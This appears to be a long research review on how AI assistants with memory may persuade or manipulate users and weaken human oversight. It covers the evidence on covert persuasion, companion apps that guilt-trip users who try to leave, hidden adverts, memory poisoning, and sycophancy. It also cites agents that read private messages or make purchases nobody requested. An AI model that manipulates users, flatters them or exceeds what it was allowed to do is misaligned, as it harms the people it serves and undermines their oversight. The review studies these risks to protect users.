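These conversations were short, and their purpose was usually obvious. A familiar assistant could instead push gently for months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

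The covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot with a hidden political agenda will convert its users, but weaker evidence about how persuasive covert argument is when people encounter it. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people don't discuss economic policy with an assistant every day. If the subject came up for one person in ten, and the argument moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as open argument does, the average effect across the whole group would be only 0.034.

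The study can't show what memory contributes. Its groups differed in whether and how the chatbot tried to persuade them, and the abstract doesn't mention whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory could let a chatbot return to the policy in later chats or recall which arguments had worked, instead of starting again each time.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models influenced people when the researchers told them to argue a side, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world at all. He may be right about politics, but covert influence on what people buy would be harder to detect because there are no polls on individual purchases.

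### Politics is an unusual subject

Results about political opinions may not carry over to purchases, health or relationships. People ask assistants what to buy, what to cook or what to say to a sister far more often than they ask about politics, and each request gives the assistant an opportunity to slant its answer without having to raise the subject itself.

Personal facts are also more relevant to personal decisions. A bad knee is a good reason to choose one pair of running shoes over another, but it has no bearing on the right level of tariffs. Tailoring may have added little in the political conversations partly because the facts about people gave the models few new reasons to offer. In the UK study of personal advice, by contrast, people were slightly more likely to follow the advice when the model had information about their problems.

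Political claims also have opponents, so someone who hears a one-sided case for a policy will probably hear the other side from a newspaper or a colleague. But no one campaigns against a particular mattress, and a user whose assistant tells her that a friend is taking advantage of her can't look up whether that's true. The friend could give another account, but only if the user asks for it.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the initial persuasive effect remained. Losing more than half of the effect before election day is a serious problem for a political campaign. But a seller needs to persuade a buyer only once, and may not care if the buyer has doubts after the return period has ended.

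Finally, people can act differently without changing their beliefs. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of the economics stayed much the same, so a questionnaire about beliefs would have missed most of the effect.

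*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on people's political behaviour as well as their attitudes. It notes that if the two kinds of effect are only loosely related, experiments that measure only attitudes may tell us little about behaviour.

### What a long record gives away

People who confide in an assistant supply the information somebody would need to exploit them. The DeepMind trial found signs that memory makes people confide more, and stored notes in the donated ChatGPT files often covered health, fears and wishes. In one long conversation, a user might reveal that she is worried about money. Over a year, she may also mention when her bonus arrives, that she shops when she is upset and that her mother is ill.

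A manipulator can do little with any one of these facts, but can combine them to work out what to offer her, when to offer it and how to make it hard to refuse. Twenty facts form 190 pairs and forty form 780, so doubling the record roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs are useless, but a language model can search through them with very little computation.

Memory also lets an assistant use information outside the setting in which the user shared it. A user might describe her loneliness to get comfort, without expecting the same product to later help her choose a subscription. A friend could also exploit what she confided, but friends usually have no sales target and would risk their reputation by doing so.

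This argument is plausible, but the size of the record may matter less than it implies. Matz and colleagues tailored messages to a single trait and still found some effects. When they gave ChatGPT a fuller profile, it tended to write one sentence for each trait without combining them, so they went back to using one trait. Newer models write much better, but more information still doesn't necessarily bring more influence. None of the persuasion experiments above used intimate weaknesses that people had revealed over months, because exploiting them could cause real harm.

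Users might also defer to an assistant's record of their own past. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes research by Pataranutaporn and colleagues on whether a malicious chatbot can make people remember things that didn't happen by slipping small falsehoods into a conversation. If an assistant has kept notes for a year, a user who is unsure what she said in March may trust the notes over her own memory. This hasn't been tested, but using false notes this way would be manipulation in the full sense, because she would have no argument to assess.

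Both the company that runs an assistant and outsiders could manipulate its users. Outsiders can plant false entries in the assistant's memory, which may then distort later answers without the user noticing.

### "Please don't leave"

The clearest evidence of manipulation by commercial chatbots concerns the moment when people say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three collections, and in more than 50% of the longest ones. Involved users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to stop them.

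The researchers then tested six popular companion apps with 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with an emotional tactic. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?") and others to curiosity, for example by offering to show the user a selfie. Some were written as if the companion were physically holding the user back.

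In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Since most people do little after saying goodbye, a few extra messages can multiply the total. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

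These tactics fit the definition of manipulation well, because the user has decided to go and the reply gives her no good reason to change her mind. They don't depend on a long acquaintance, since a companion has very little to remember after four messages. But memory could make them more personal. "Before you go, how did your mother's scan turn out?" is harder to ignore than a promised selfie. A friend might ask the same question out of concern, so it is difficult to write a rule against such messages, and difficult for users to recognise one as a tactic.

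The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use. The audit does not establish why the companions used these tactics. A company may have written them into the companions' instructions, or a model may have learned them in training because they kept people talking.

### Adverts chosen from memory

Advertising makes what ordinary assistants remember about users commercially useful. OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October, adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the Free and Go plans see labelled adverts below ChatGPT's answers. More expensive plans have no adverts.

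According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use memories and past chats to choose which adverts to show when ad personalization is on. Users can turn off only this use of memory, or turn off ad personalization entirely, in which case ChatGPT chooses adverts based on the current conversation and basic details such as general location. Personalized adverts were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

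OpenAI says that adverts never influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see chats or memories, only totals such as the number of clicks. It also says it doesn't place adverts in Temporary Chats, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. In March it reported that adverts had no effect on measures of consumer trust, but it published no figures.

Under OpenAI's rules, a user won't see a mattress advert while she is discussing her back pain, but OpenAI doesn't state whether a stored note about the pain could help select one when she asks about bedroom furniture. If she has personalization on, the information used to choose adverts can also include the current conversation, "including personalized model responses". Her memories might therefore affect which adverts she sees by shaping ChatGPT's answers, even if she has stopped ChatGPT from using them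 for advertising directly.

A labelled advert is easy to recognise, and easier to ignore than a conversation. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after they click an advert (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). The advertiser sees only the messages people send it, so the agent would have to learn about them by asking. But the fund experiment showed how far a chatbot can push people towards a worse product, even when they know that the bank behind it has an interest in their choice.

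Google has been more cautious with Gemini. It has said that Gemini chats "are not being used to show you ads", but it has also announced plans to bring adverts to the app, according to BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More*. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has acknowledged adverts are coming to AI Mode in its search engine, including for people who have connected their email and photos through Personal Intelligence. At the time of that report, Google had not ruled out using email to choose the adverts in future.

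Hiding an advert inside an answer is different from all of this. Tang and Shin (2026) studied the practice in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, and many participants reported that the AI had influenced their decisions. A user can't discount a hidden advert as paid promotion, because she takes it for advice. Memory would make the advert harder to recognise, since a recommendation that fits her life looks like the help she values the assistant for.

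### Which risks are real?

Researchers have shown that, even without memory of the user, companion apps use emotional pressure to keep people talking, and a chatbot instructed to promote a bad deal can lead many people to take it. Tailored arguments can also be slightly more persuasive than untailored ones, though in politics a company would achieve more by training its model to persuade.

Memory plausibly makes hidden selling and personal appeals to stay more effective, because it helps the assistant choose relevant reasons and good moments to use them. I worry more about these than about assistants slowly changing people's politics, where the best evidence so far is reassuring. But no one has tested whether a year of being remembered makes people easier to manipulate, or whether an assistant can build trust with good advice and then use it to get bad advice accepted.

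A direct test would give every participant an assistant with the same hidden aim, such as selling the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds, but let the assistant remember only half of the participants. If half of the people using an assistant without memory chose the more expensive fund, and memory raised that share by 4 percentage points, the test would need about 3,300 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was smaller, but it varied memory, so its separate results on persuasion could provide a first estimate.

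## What happens to human oversight when people trust a familiar assistant?

Human oversight means people watch what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. Users oversee their own assistant, for instance by approving a purchase before the assistant pays for it. Researchers and regulators oversee assistants in general by testing how these systems treat many different people. Trust can make users less watchful, and memory makes assistants harder for outsiders to test.

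### An agent that already has the answer

User oversight matters most with agents, assistants that can take actions such as sending emails, changing files or booking flights. An agent may stop to ask for permission ("Can I delete this folder?") or for clarification ("Which hotel do you prefer?"). Memory mainly reduces requests for clarification, because a stored preference supplies the answer. Most users will welcome this, but each question also gave them a chance to notice that the agent had misunderstood.

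Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users' preferences change in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Their agent learned the tastes of 40 simulated users in household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, and of 20 simulated online shoppers. They then changed those tastes and gave the agent a chance to adapt. One version could ask questions before acting but was never told afterwards when it had made a mistake. After the tastes changed, this version was regularly wrong, but it rarely asked questions if its notes already contained an answer.

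In the household tasks, this version succeeded 36% of the time after the change, compared with 45% for an agent with no memory. In the shopping tasks, it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 27% for the agent without memory, so outdated notes aren't always worse than none. Agents that received feedback on their mistakes succeeded 67% to 70% of the time in both settings.

Current memory systems may be worse at learning when to leave people alone. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared how well four of them learned how a user wants to be helped. Those that searched stored notes did no better than an agent without memory. One that kept its notes in files did better, but it applied preferences where they didn't belong.

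### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The largest set of data on how oversight changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Claude Code, an agent for programmers that by default asks for approval before each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

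Anthropic suggests that automatic approval rises because experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. The rise looks like complacency, but interruptions also rise, and people who had stopped watching would presumably interrupt less. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. They supervised less without obvious harm, although the product was also improving.

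But users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. If their turns contain twice as many actions as those of less experienced users, their 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be a slightly lower rate per action than the other group's 5. Anthropic didn't count the harmful actions that users missed, so its data can't show whether more frequent interruptions mean better oversight.

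For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with an agent's requests over time. One interviewee who kept seeing similar requests said, "after that, I stopped caring". But 77% of survey respondents to these questions said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain wider access to the computer. The researchers warn that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

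These findings don't isolate the effect of memory, because experienced programmers have also had more practice, and those who dislike giving an agent control may have stopped using it. Checking only the result is also safer for code, which programmers can run to see whether it works, than for legal advice or medical decisions, which have no such quick test.

Approving every action isn't very effective oversight either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and blocked only 60% of these, but they still reported a high degree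 of control.

Some users may have welcomed the extra help, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. But 35% also let the assistant read private messages. The users had used the assistant for only a few minutes, so neither memory nor long familiarity can explain their approvals.

### Booking the usual flight

Suppose a user flies to Lisbon for work several times a year. Her assistant's notes say that she likes the 6 a.m. departure, doesn't mind a short connection in Madrid and buys the cheapest non-refundable fare. The assistant has booked eleven trips this way without a problem. Then she injures her knee. In a chat about exercises, she mentions that she will be on crutches until March, but she doesn't ask the assistant to update her travel preferences. A week later she asks it to book the usual flight for the 14th.

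| Step | What happens | Can she catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | She asks for "the usual" | Yes, if she thinks to mention the crutches |
| Memory search | The assistant finds her travel notes but not the remark about her knee | No, because she doesn't see the search |
| Clarification | It asks nothing, because the notes answer every question | No, because there is no question to prompt her |
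| Choice | It picks the flight with a 40-minute connection | Not until it shows her the choice |
| Approval | It shows the times and the price of £180 and asks whether to pay | Yes, and this is the last chance before she pays |
| Feedback | She misses the connection and tells the assistant why | Too late for this trip |

A check would do the most good at the approval step. She knows about her knee, and the itinerary shows the 40 minutes. But she may approve it without reading it, because everything she usually looks for is right: the city, date, price and her favourite departure. Nothing on the screen mentions crutches. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself.

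The eleven good trips are also weaker evidence of the assistant's reliability than they seem. If each booking has a 5% chance of clashing with some change in her life, she still has a 57% chance of eleven in a row without a problem (0.95 to the power of 11). At that rate, a check that always catches the error saves her an average of £9 per booking, which is probably worth two minutes. The actual risk is close to zero while her life stays the same and very high just after it changes, when the assistant's record is least useful as a guide.

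*STALE* (2026) tests assistants on 400 scenarios in which later events make an old memory invalid without anyone saying so. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which a user who is always asleep by 10:30 p.m. takes an evening job and now gets home after midnight. The landlord then offers a lower rent if the user locks the gate by hand at 10:15 every night. To give good advice, the assistant must infer from the new job that the user won't be home to lock the gate, even though the user never said their bedtime had changed.

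An assistant can find the newer fact and still act on the older one. Xiang and colleagues describe an assistant that correctly recommended resources on Indian classical music but still linked them to the user's former interest in Pacific Island texts. In the travel example, the assistant might similarly offer help with boarding but keep the 40-minute connection.

### Handing over the judgement as well

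People can also give up oversight in conversation, by letting an assistant decide what is true, what is right or what they should do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 for signs of this. One model filtered out conversations where this was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers worked from grouped summaries and didn't read individual conversations.

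They call a person disempowered when her beliefs become inaccurate, or when her value judgements or actions stop reflecting her own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than confirmed harm.

| Pattern | What counts as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
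| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the assistant | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the assistant as a superior | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild forms of the three kinds of distortion were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe cases were concentrated in personal subjects and reached about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

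Users who handed over moral judgements typically asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude gave a verdict, sometimes calling the partner "toxic", and the users rarely objected. Others asked for messages to send to a lover or relative and used them word for word. Some regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that these people asked for the verdicts and scripts and weren't passive victims of manipulation. Claude supplied what they asked for when it could have helped them think.

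People who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert or mentor, and some called it "Master". The true rate of this behavior is probably lower than 1 in 3,900, because the classifier also flagged people who made Claude call *them* master. Moderate or severe distortion was more common in conversations where users treated Claude as an authority, and so were signs that users had acted on the distortion. Deferring to an adviser can still be sensible, as it often is with a doctor.

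The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone deferred more over time. If every user has 260 conversations a year and 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe, that could mean almost a fifth of users have at least one severe conversation a year, or that one user in 1,300 has only severe conversations. The user in the second case needs help much more urgently, but only a study that follows people across conversations could identify them.

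The study also doesn't show what memory contributes. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases rose sharply around June 2025. Claude couldn't search past chats until August, so memory didn't start that rise. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether it came from changes in the models, in the users or in who chose to leave a rating. They also suggest that an assistant that remembers a person's values might distort those values less.

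### Testing an assistant that differs for everyone

A tester who opens a new account sees only how an assistant responds to someone it has no information about. That test would not have shown, for example, how much more often Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in the Reddit quarrels once it had a memory profile.

One remedy is to ask the same question with and without the notes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) does this and attributes an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without the notes is safe and the unsafe content can be traced to something in them. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without one particular memory, then classes its effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky.

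One pair of answers proves little, though, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an assistant recommended the more expensive of two hotels 50% of the time without a user's notes and 60% of the time with them, an auditor would need about 500 answers of each kind to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to that user's notes, and another user's might have the opposite effect. Users can't learn much by comparing answers with each other either, because different answers may both be right for the people who got them.

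It can be hard to tell whether an assistant used a memory. Someone with an allergy might get a warning about an ingredient because the assistant remembered her allergy, or because it would warn anyone. *Keep It InMind* (2026) checked an automated judge of such answers and found that it was right 85% of the time. In every mistake, the judge credited memory for an answer that hadn't used it.

Auditors also need notes to test with, and real ones are full of private information. *MemAudit* (2026) uses invented users, so the researchers know exactly what the assistant should have remembered. They acknowledge that invented users don't cover everything real people do, especially people who guard their privacy or whose lives change quickly.

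### Satisfied users and undetected errors

A company could instead wait for users to complain, but users are least likely to notice mistakes that match what they already believe. Suppose an assistant without memory gives 100 wrong answers. Half contradict the user's beliefs and half match them. Users report 40% of the first group and only 4% of the second, so the company receives 22 complaints. Now suppose memory makes the assistant more agreeable, and it gives 120 wrong answers, of which 20 contradict the user's beliefs and 100 match them. At the same reporting rates, complaints fall to 12, so the product appears to have improved even though it gives 20% more wrong answers.

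The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied show a similar problem. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often statements of regret, that people had acted against their own values. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations above average, because they didn't know anything was wrong.

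Automatic safeguards may also miss the pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they can overlook problems that develop over many conversations. For example, a request to draft a text message looks harmless on its own, even if it is the user's fortieth that month.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

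High-risk systems fall into two main groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, which the law firm Cobalt says include recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council delayed them in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Cobalt explains that the rules were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines companies need weren't ready. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, according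 to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Most everyday assistants fall outside Article 14 because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Planning a holiday, drafting a message and discussing a sore back aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The 2026 changes also narrowed the rules for products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system used only for user assistance or convenience, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count as a safety component. Other parts of the Act still apply to everyday assistants, including its bans on certain practices.

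Article 14 also fits private use poorly, because it was written for organisations that run a system and can assign someone to oversee it. The user of a personal assistant has to oversee the same advice she relies on. For example, a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications will have to provide for human oversight, in most cases from December 2027. But Article 14 does not require oversight when a customer asks her own assistant, which has two years of notes on her finances, whether to take the loan.

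## Which measures keep the benefits of memory and limit overreliance?

The bank customer whose assistant has two years of notes on her finances could turn memory off to stop the notes from influencing its advice. She would then have to explain her income, debts and plans every time she asked about money, and the advice would be worse if she forgot to mention a debt. Most measures against overreliance have similar drawbacks, so we need to consider the drawbacks of each one as well as whether it works.

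People value memory. One participant interviewed for *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) wanted an assistant to remember their profession so that they wouldn't have to explain it again. All 14 teenagers interviewed for *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) wanted a chatbot to store past conversations in some form, although some had concerns. Memory probably helps most when repeating things is hard, as it is for someone who types slowly or takes nine medicines. It can also prevent harm, as when an assistant remembers a nut allergy and leaves nuts out of a recipe.

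### Finding and deleting what an assistant has stored

Many people can't find the right control to delete an unwanted note. Xu and colleagues asked 15 regular AI users to deal with information they didn't want an assistant to keep. With controls like those in current products, only three found the memory page. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which may leave the memory in place.

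The memory page may also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five products in June and July 2026. The researchers told each product up to 83 personal details about two invented people in conversation, then compared what its memory page showed with what the product revealed when asked directly. They then deleted everything and asked again.

| Product | Extra details revealed by direct questions | Answers that revealed a detail after full deletion |
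|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31 points | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 30 points | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 35 points | 10.4% |
| Claude | 0 points | 2.1% |
| Replika | 10 points | 15.4% |

The first column shows the share of details each assistant revealed when the researchers asked directly, minus the share shown on its memory page, in percentage points. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details on a memory page, though Gemini has since added a summary for some users.

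These figures are rough. OpenAI and Anthropic both replaced their memory systems around the time of the test. Copilot's results also varied strangely. After a full deletion, it still revealed 24% of the details the researchers asked about directly from one set of conversations, but only 2% from another set, which had led it to store more.

That second set included pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", which increased the share of details that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%, and the share that Claude stored from 31% to 47%. A user who pastes in an email to summarize it could therefore create notes without meaning to. Assistants also store notes when users don't ask them to. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) counted 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had directly requested fewer than 5% of them. Dash and colleagues found something similar.

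Deletion can fail because the same fact may be stored in several places. *MemCut* (2026) tested deletion in memory systems for AI agents. Even after the researchers deleted all 20 records retrieved by a deletion request, they could still recover the secret it targeted in 43% to 51% of cases with two of the systems, and in 66% to 72% with a third.

Asking an assistant whether it has forgotten something is a poor test. After an extensive clean-up of one system, 76% to 82% of the secrets that researchers could still recover did not appear in its ordinary answers. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) found that an experimental assistant disclosed fewer of the facts it was meant to forget when the stored entries were removed than when it was only told to forget them. Even after the entries were removed, an attacker could tell that the memory had once contained those facts.

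For now, the safest course is to delete both the memory and the conversation, as one participant in the study by Xu and colleagues did, though that participant still wasn't sure the deletion had worked.

### Keeping information out of memory

It may be easier to avoid storing something than to remove it later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer temporary chats that don't add to memory, but users have to choose one before they start. People often realise too late that they have said something private. One participant recalled rambling to an assistant late at night, half awake.

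A setting that stops an assistant from saving a chat to memory doesn't necessarily stop it from using existing memories in that chat. Someone who wants an independent second opinion needs an assistant that can't read its existing notes about her, whether or not it saves new ones.

Xu and colleagues built a system called FENCE that lets people decide in advance what an assistant shouldn't store. They first collected 179 cases in which people had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted them into 15 categories, ranging from those familiar from privacy law, such as health, to less familiar ones, such as negative self-image. Context matters too, since a person may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech but not that they are looking for another job.

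With FENCE, a user selects categories once. If a later conversation falls into one of them, FENCE keeps it out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user changes this. The assistant can still use the information during that conversation.

The same 15 people tried FENCE and the ordinary controls. Twelve found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember and why, and ten trusted its handling of memory more. Their reported mental effort didn't fall significantly. The sample was small, and each person used a prototype for under an hour, so we don't know whether they would keep the same settings for a year.

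More trust isn't always an improvement. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that a display of a chatbot's inner workings made people trust it more but didn't make them more confident that they could predict its behaviour. A reassuring privacy screen could similarly make people trust an assistant's advice more without making the advice better.

FENCE also removes useful memories by mistake. The best model tested found 94% of the category matches in a set of messages, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. Sensitive messages were common in this set, so roughly one in ten possible matches was real. If only one in 50 were real in everyday use and the model's error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of its reported matches would be wrong.

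FENCE excludes the whole conversation, so each mistake can remove a lot of unrelated context. One participant pointed out that a long chat may contain months of it. The same participant wanted an assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past, which a filter could easily misclassify as the user's own.

Dash and colleagues designed a tool, Attribution Shield, that acts even earlier, before the user sends a message. It predicts what ChatGPT would store, warns the user if that information is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the new wordings to be more private, and two of the researchers judged 87% to 91% of them to be just as useful.

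No users tried the tool, and the test probably understates how much it worsens answers. The researchers chose messages that had produced a memory without needing any earlier conversation, and such messages lose little when they become more general. But someone who wants to quit while taking a particular antidepressant would lose the part of the answer that matters most to her if the tool made her message more general.

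### Separate memories and expiry dates

Another option is to let an assistant store information but limit where it can use that information or for how long. Separate memories for work and private life can prevent embarrassing leaks. In a test by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini sent emails for a user and disclosed 59 of 83 details to an outside recipient at least once, including health information. An assistant without access to health notes could not have disclosed that health information.

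But separating health from travel would have made it even harder for the traveller's assistant to consider her crutches when booking her flight.

An expiry date would suit the memory of her crutches, since she needed them only until March. In the interviews for *Before Bringing It Up*, one user thought an assistant should remember a passing mood for only a week. But it should never forget an allergy. People also disagree about what to keep. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), several users wanted to remove conversations with negative content, one wanted to preserve everything, and another suggested blocking some memories and restoring them later.

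Users also need to know whether expired memories are deleted or only archived. *A Life of Its Own* describes a companion system, Ombre-Brain, that can move memories with low importance scores into an archive. Archived memories may stop influencing conversations, but the system still stores them.

### Deciding when to use a memory

Even a correct memory that the user wants to keep can do harm if it is used at the wrong moment. Filters that block irrelevant memories tend to block useful ones too, as the tests of memory-induced sycophancy showed. *Before Bringing It Up* proposes Reconsider, a more selective set of written instructions for AI companions. Before replying, the model checks whether a memory is still true, whether it is allowed to use it, whether using it would improve the answer, whether this is the right moment and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the memory,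 uses it without mentioning it, mentions it or asks the user first.

In one test case, a user had finished an exam and wanted to celebrate. The ordinary reply reminded the user of their sleepless nights and worries about failing by suggesting they put them aside. With Reconsider, the model mentioned only "recent tension" and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies. The first preferred the Reconsider reply in 37% of pairs and the ordinary reply in 21%. The second preferred the Reconsider reply in 51% and the ordinary reply in 28%. The rest were ties. The improvement was clearest for the DeepSeek and Gemini models and uncertain for GPT and Claude.

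Much of the advantage may have come from Reconsider's general advice about conversation. For two of the models, the researchers also tested a version that kept this advice but left out the rules about memory. On those models, the full instructions beat that version by only 6 to 8 percentage points, but beat the ordinary instructions by 20 to 22. No people judged the replies, so we don't know whether users would notice the difference.

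Reconsider can also make a model too cautious. One user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the notes mentioned a delayed project and a lease renewal. In its ordinary reply, the model asked about both. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and told the user to identify the problem. Both judges preferred the ordinary reply.

In a crisis, saying too little can be more serious. *Remembering Is Not Enough* describes 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 real users. In most of them, the simulated user experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through a conversation with an assistant that had memory. After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early (for example, long-term plans for someone who still needed calming down), compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same conversations.

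Clearly harmful or unhelpful behaviour occurred in only about 2% of sessions. However, 59% to 83% of sessions, depending on the type of crisis, lacked support that clinicians expected, most often a follow-up or a plan for next steps. That range fell to 31% to 67% if the user brought up the crisis again.

These two studies have conflicting implications. Rules that discourage an assistant from mentioning old troubles could spare people some painful reminders but could also stop it from asking how someone is after a crisis. The right rule probably depends on what the memory is about. The simulations didn't include an assistant without memory, so they can't show whether memory made the timing better or worse.

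### Making people stop and think

Other measures try to change how people treat an answer. Researchers developed and tested nearly all of them on assistants without memory.

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so many users will probably turn such a feature off if they can.

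Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions findings that forcing can even worsen automation bias and that doctors can grow tired of alerts.

A warning at the right moment may do more to limit overreliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. For some participants, an animated dog in the browser gave a warning when a separate model detected a tactic. Those participants followed 54% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 72% for people who got no warnings.

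When participants also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether writing responses helped, hurt or made no difference. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect.

The warnings reduced compliance even though 80% of all participants never reported a manipulative message. People were worst at spotting sycophancy, reporting only 4% of the sycophantic messages but following 77% of the recommendations that came with them. A warning might therefore be especially useful with an assistant whose notes make it agree too much, although nobody has tested this. False alarms, however, could put people off good advice.

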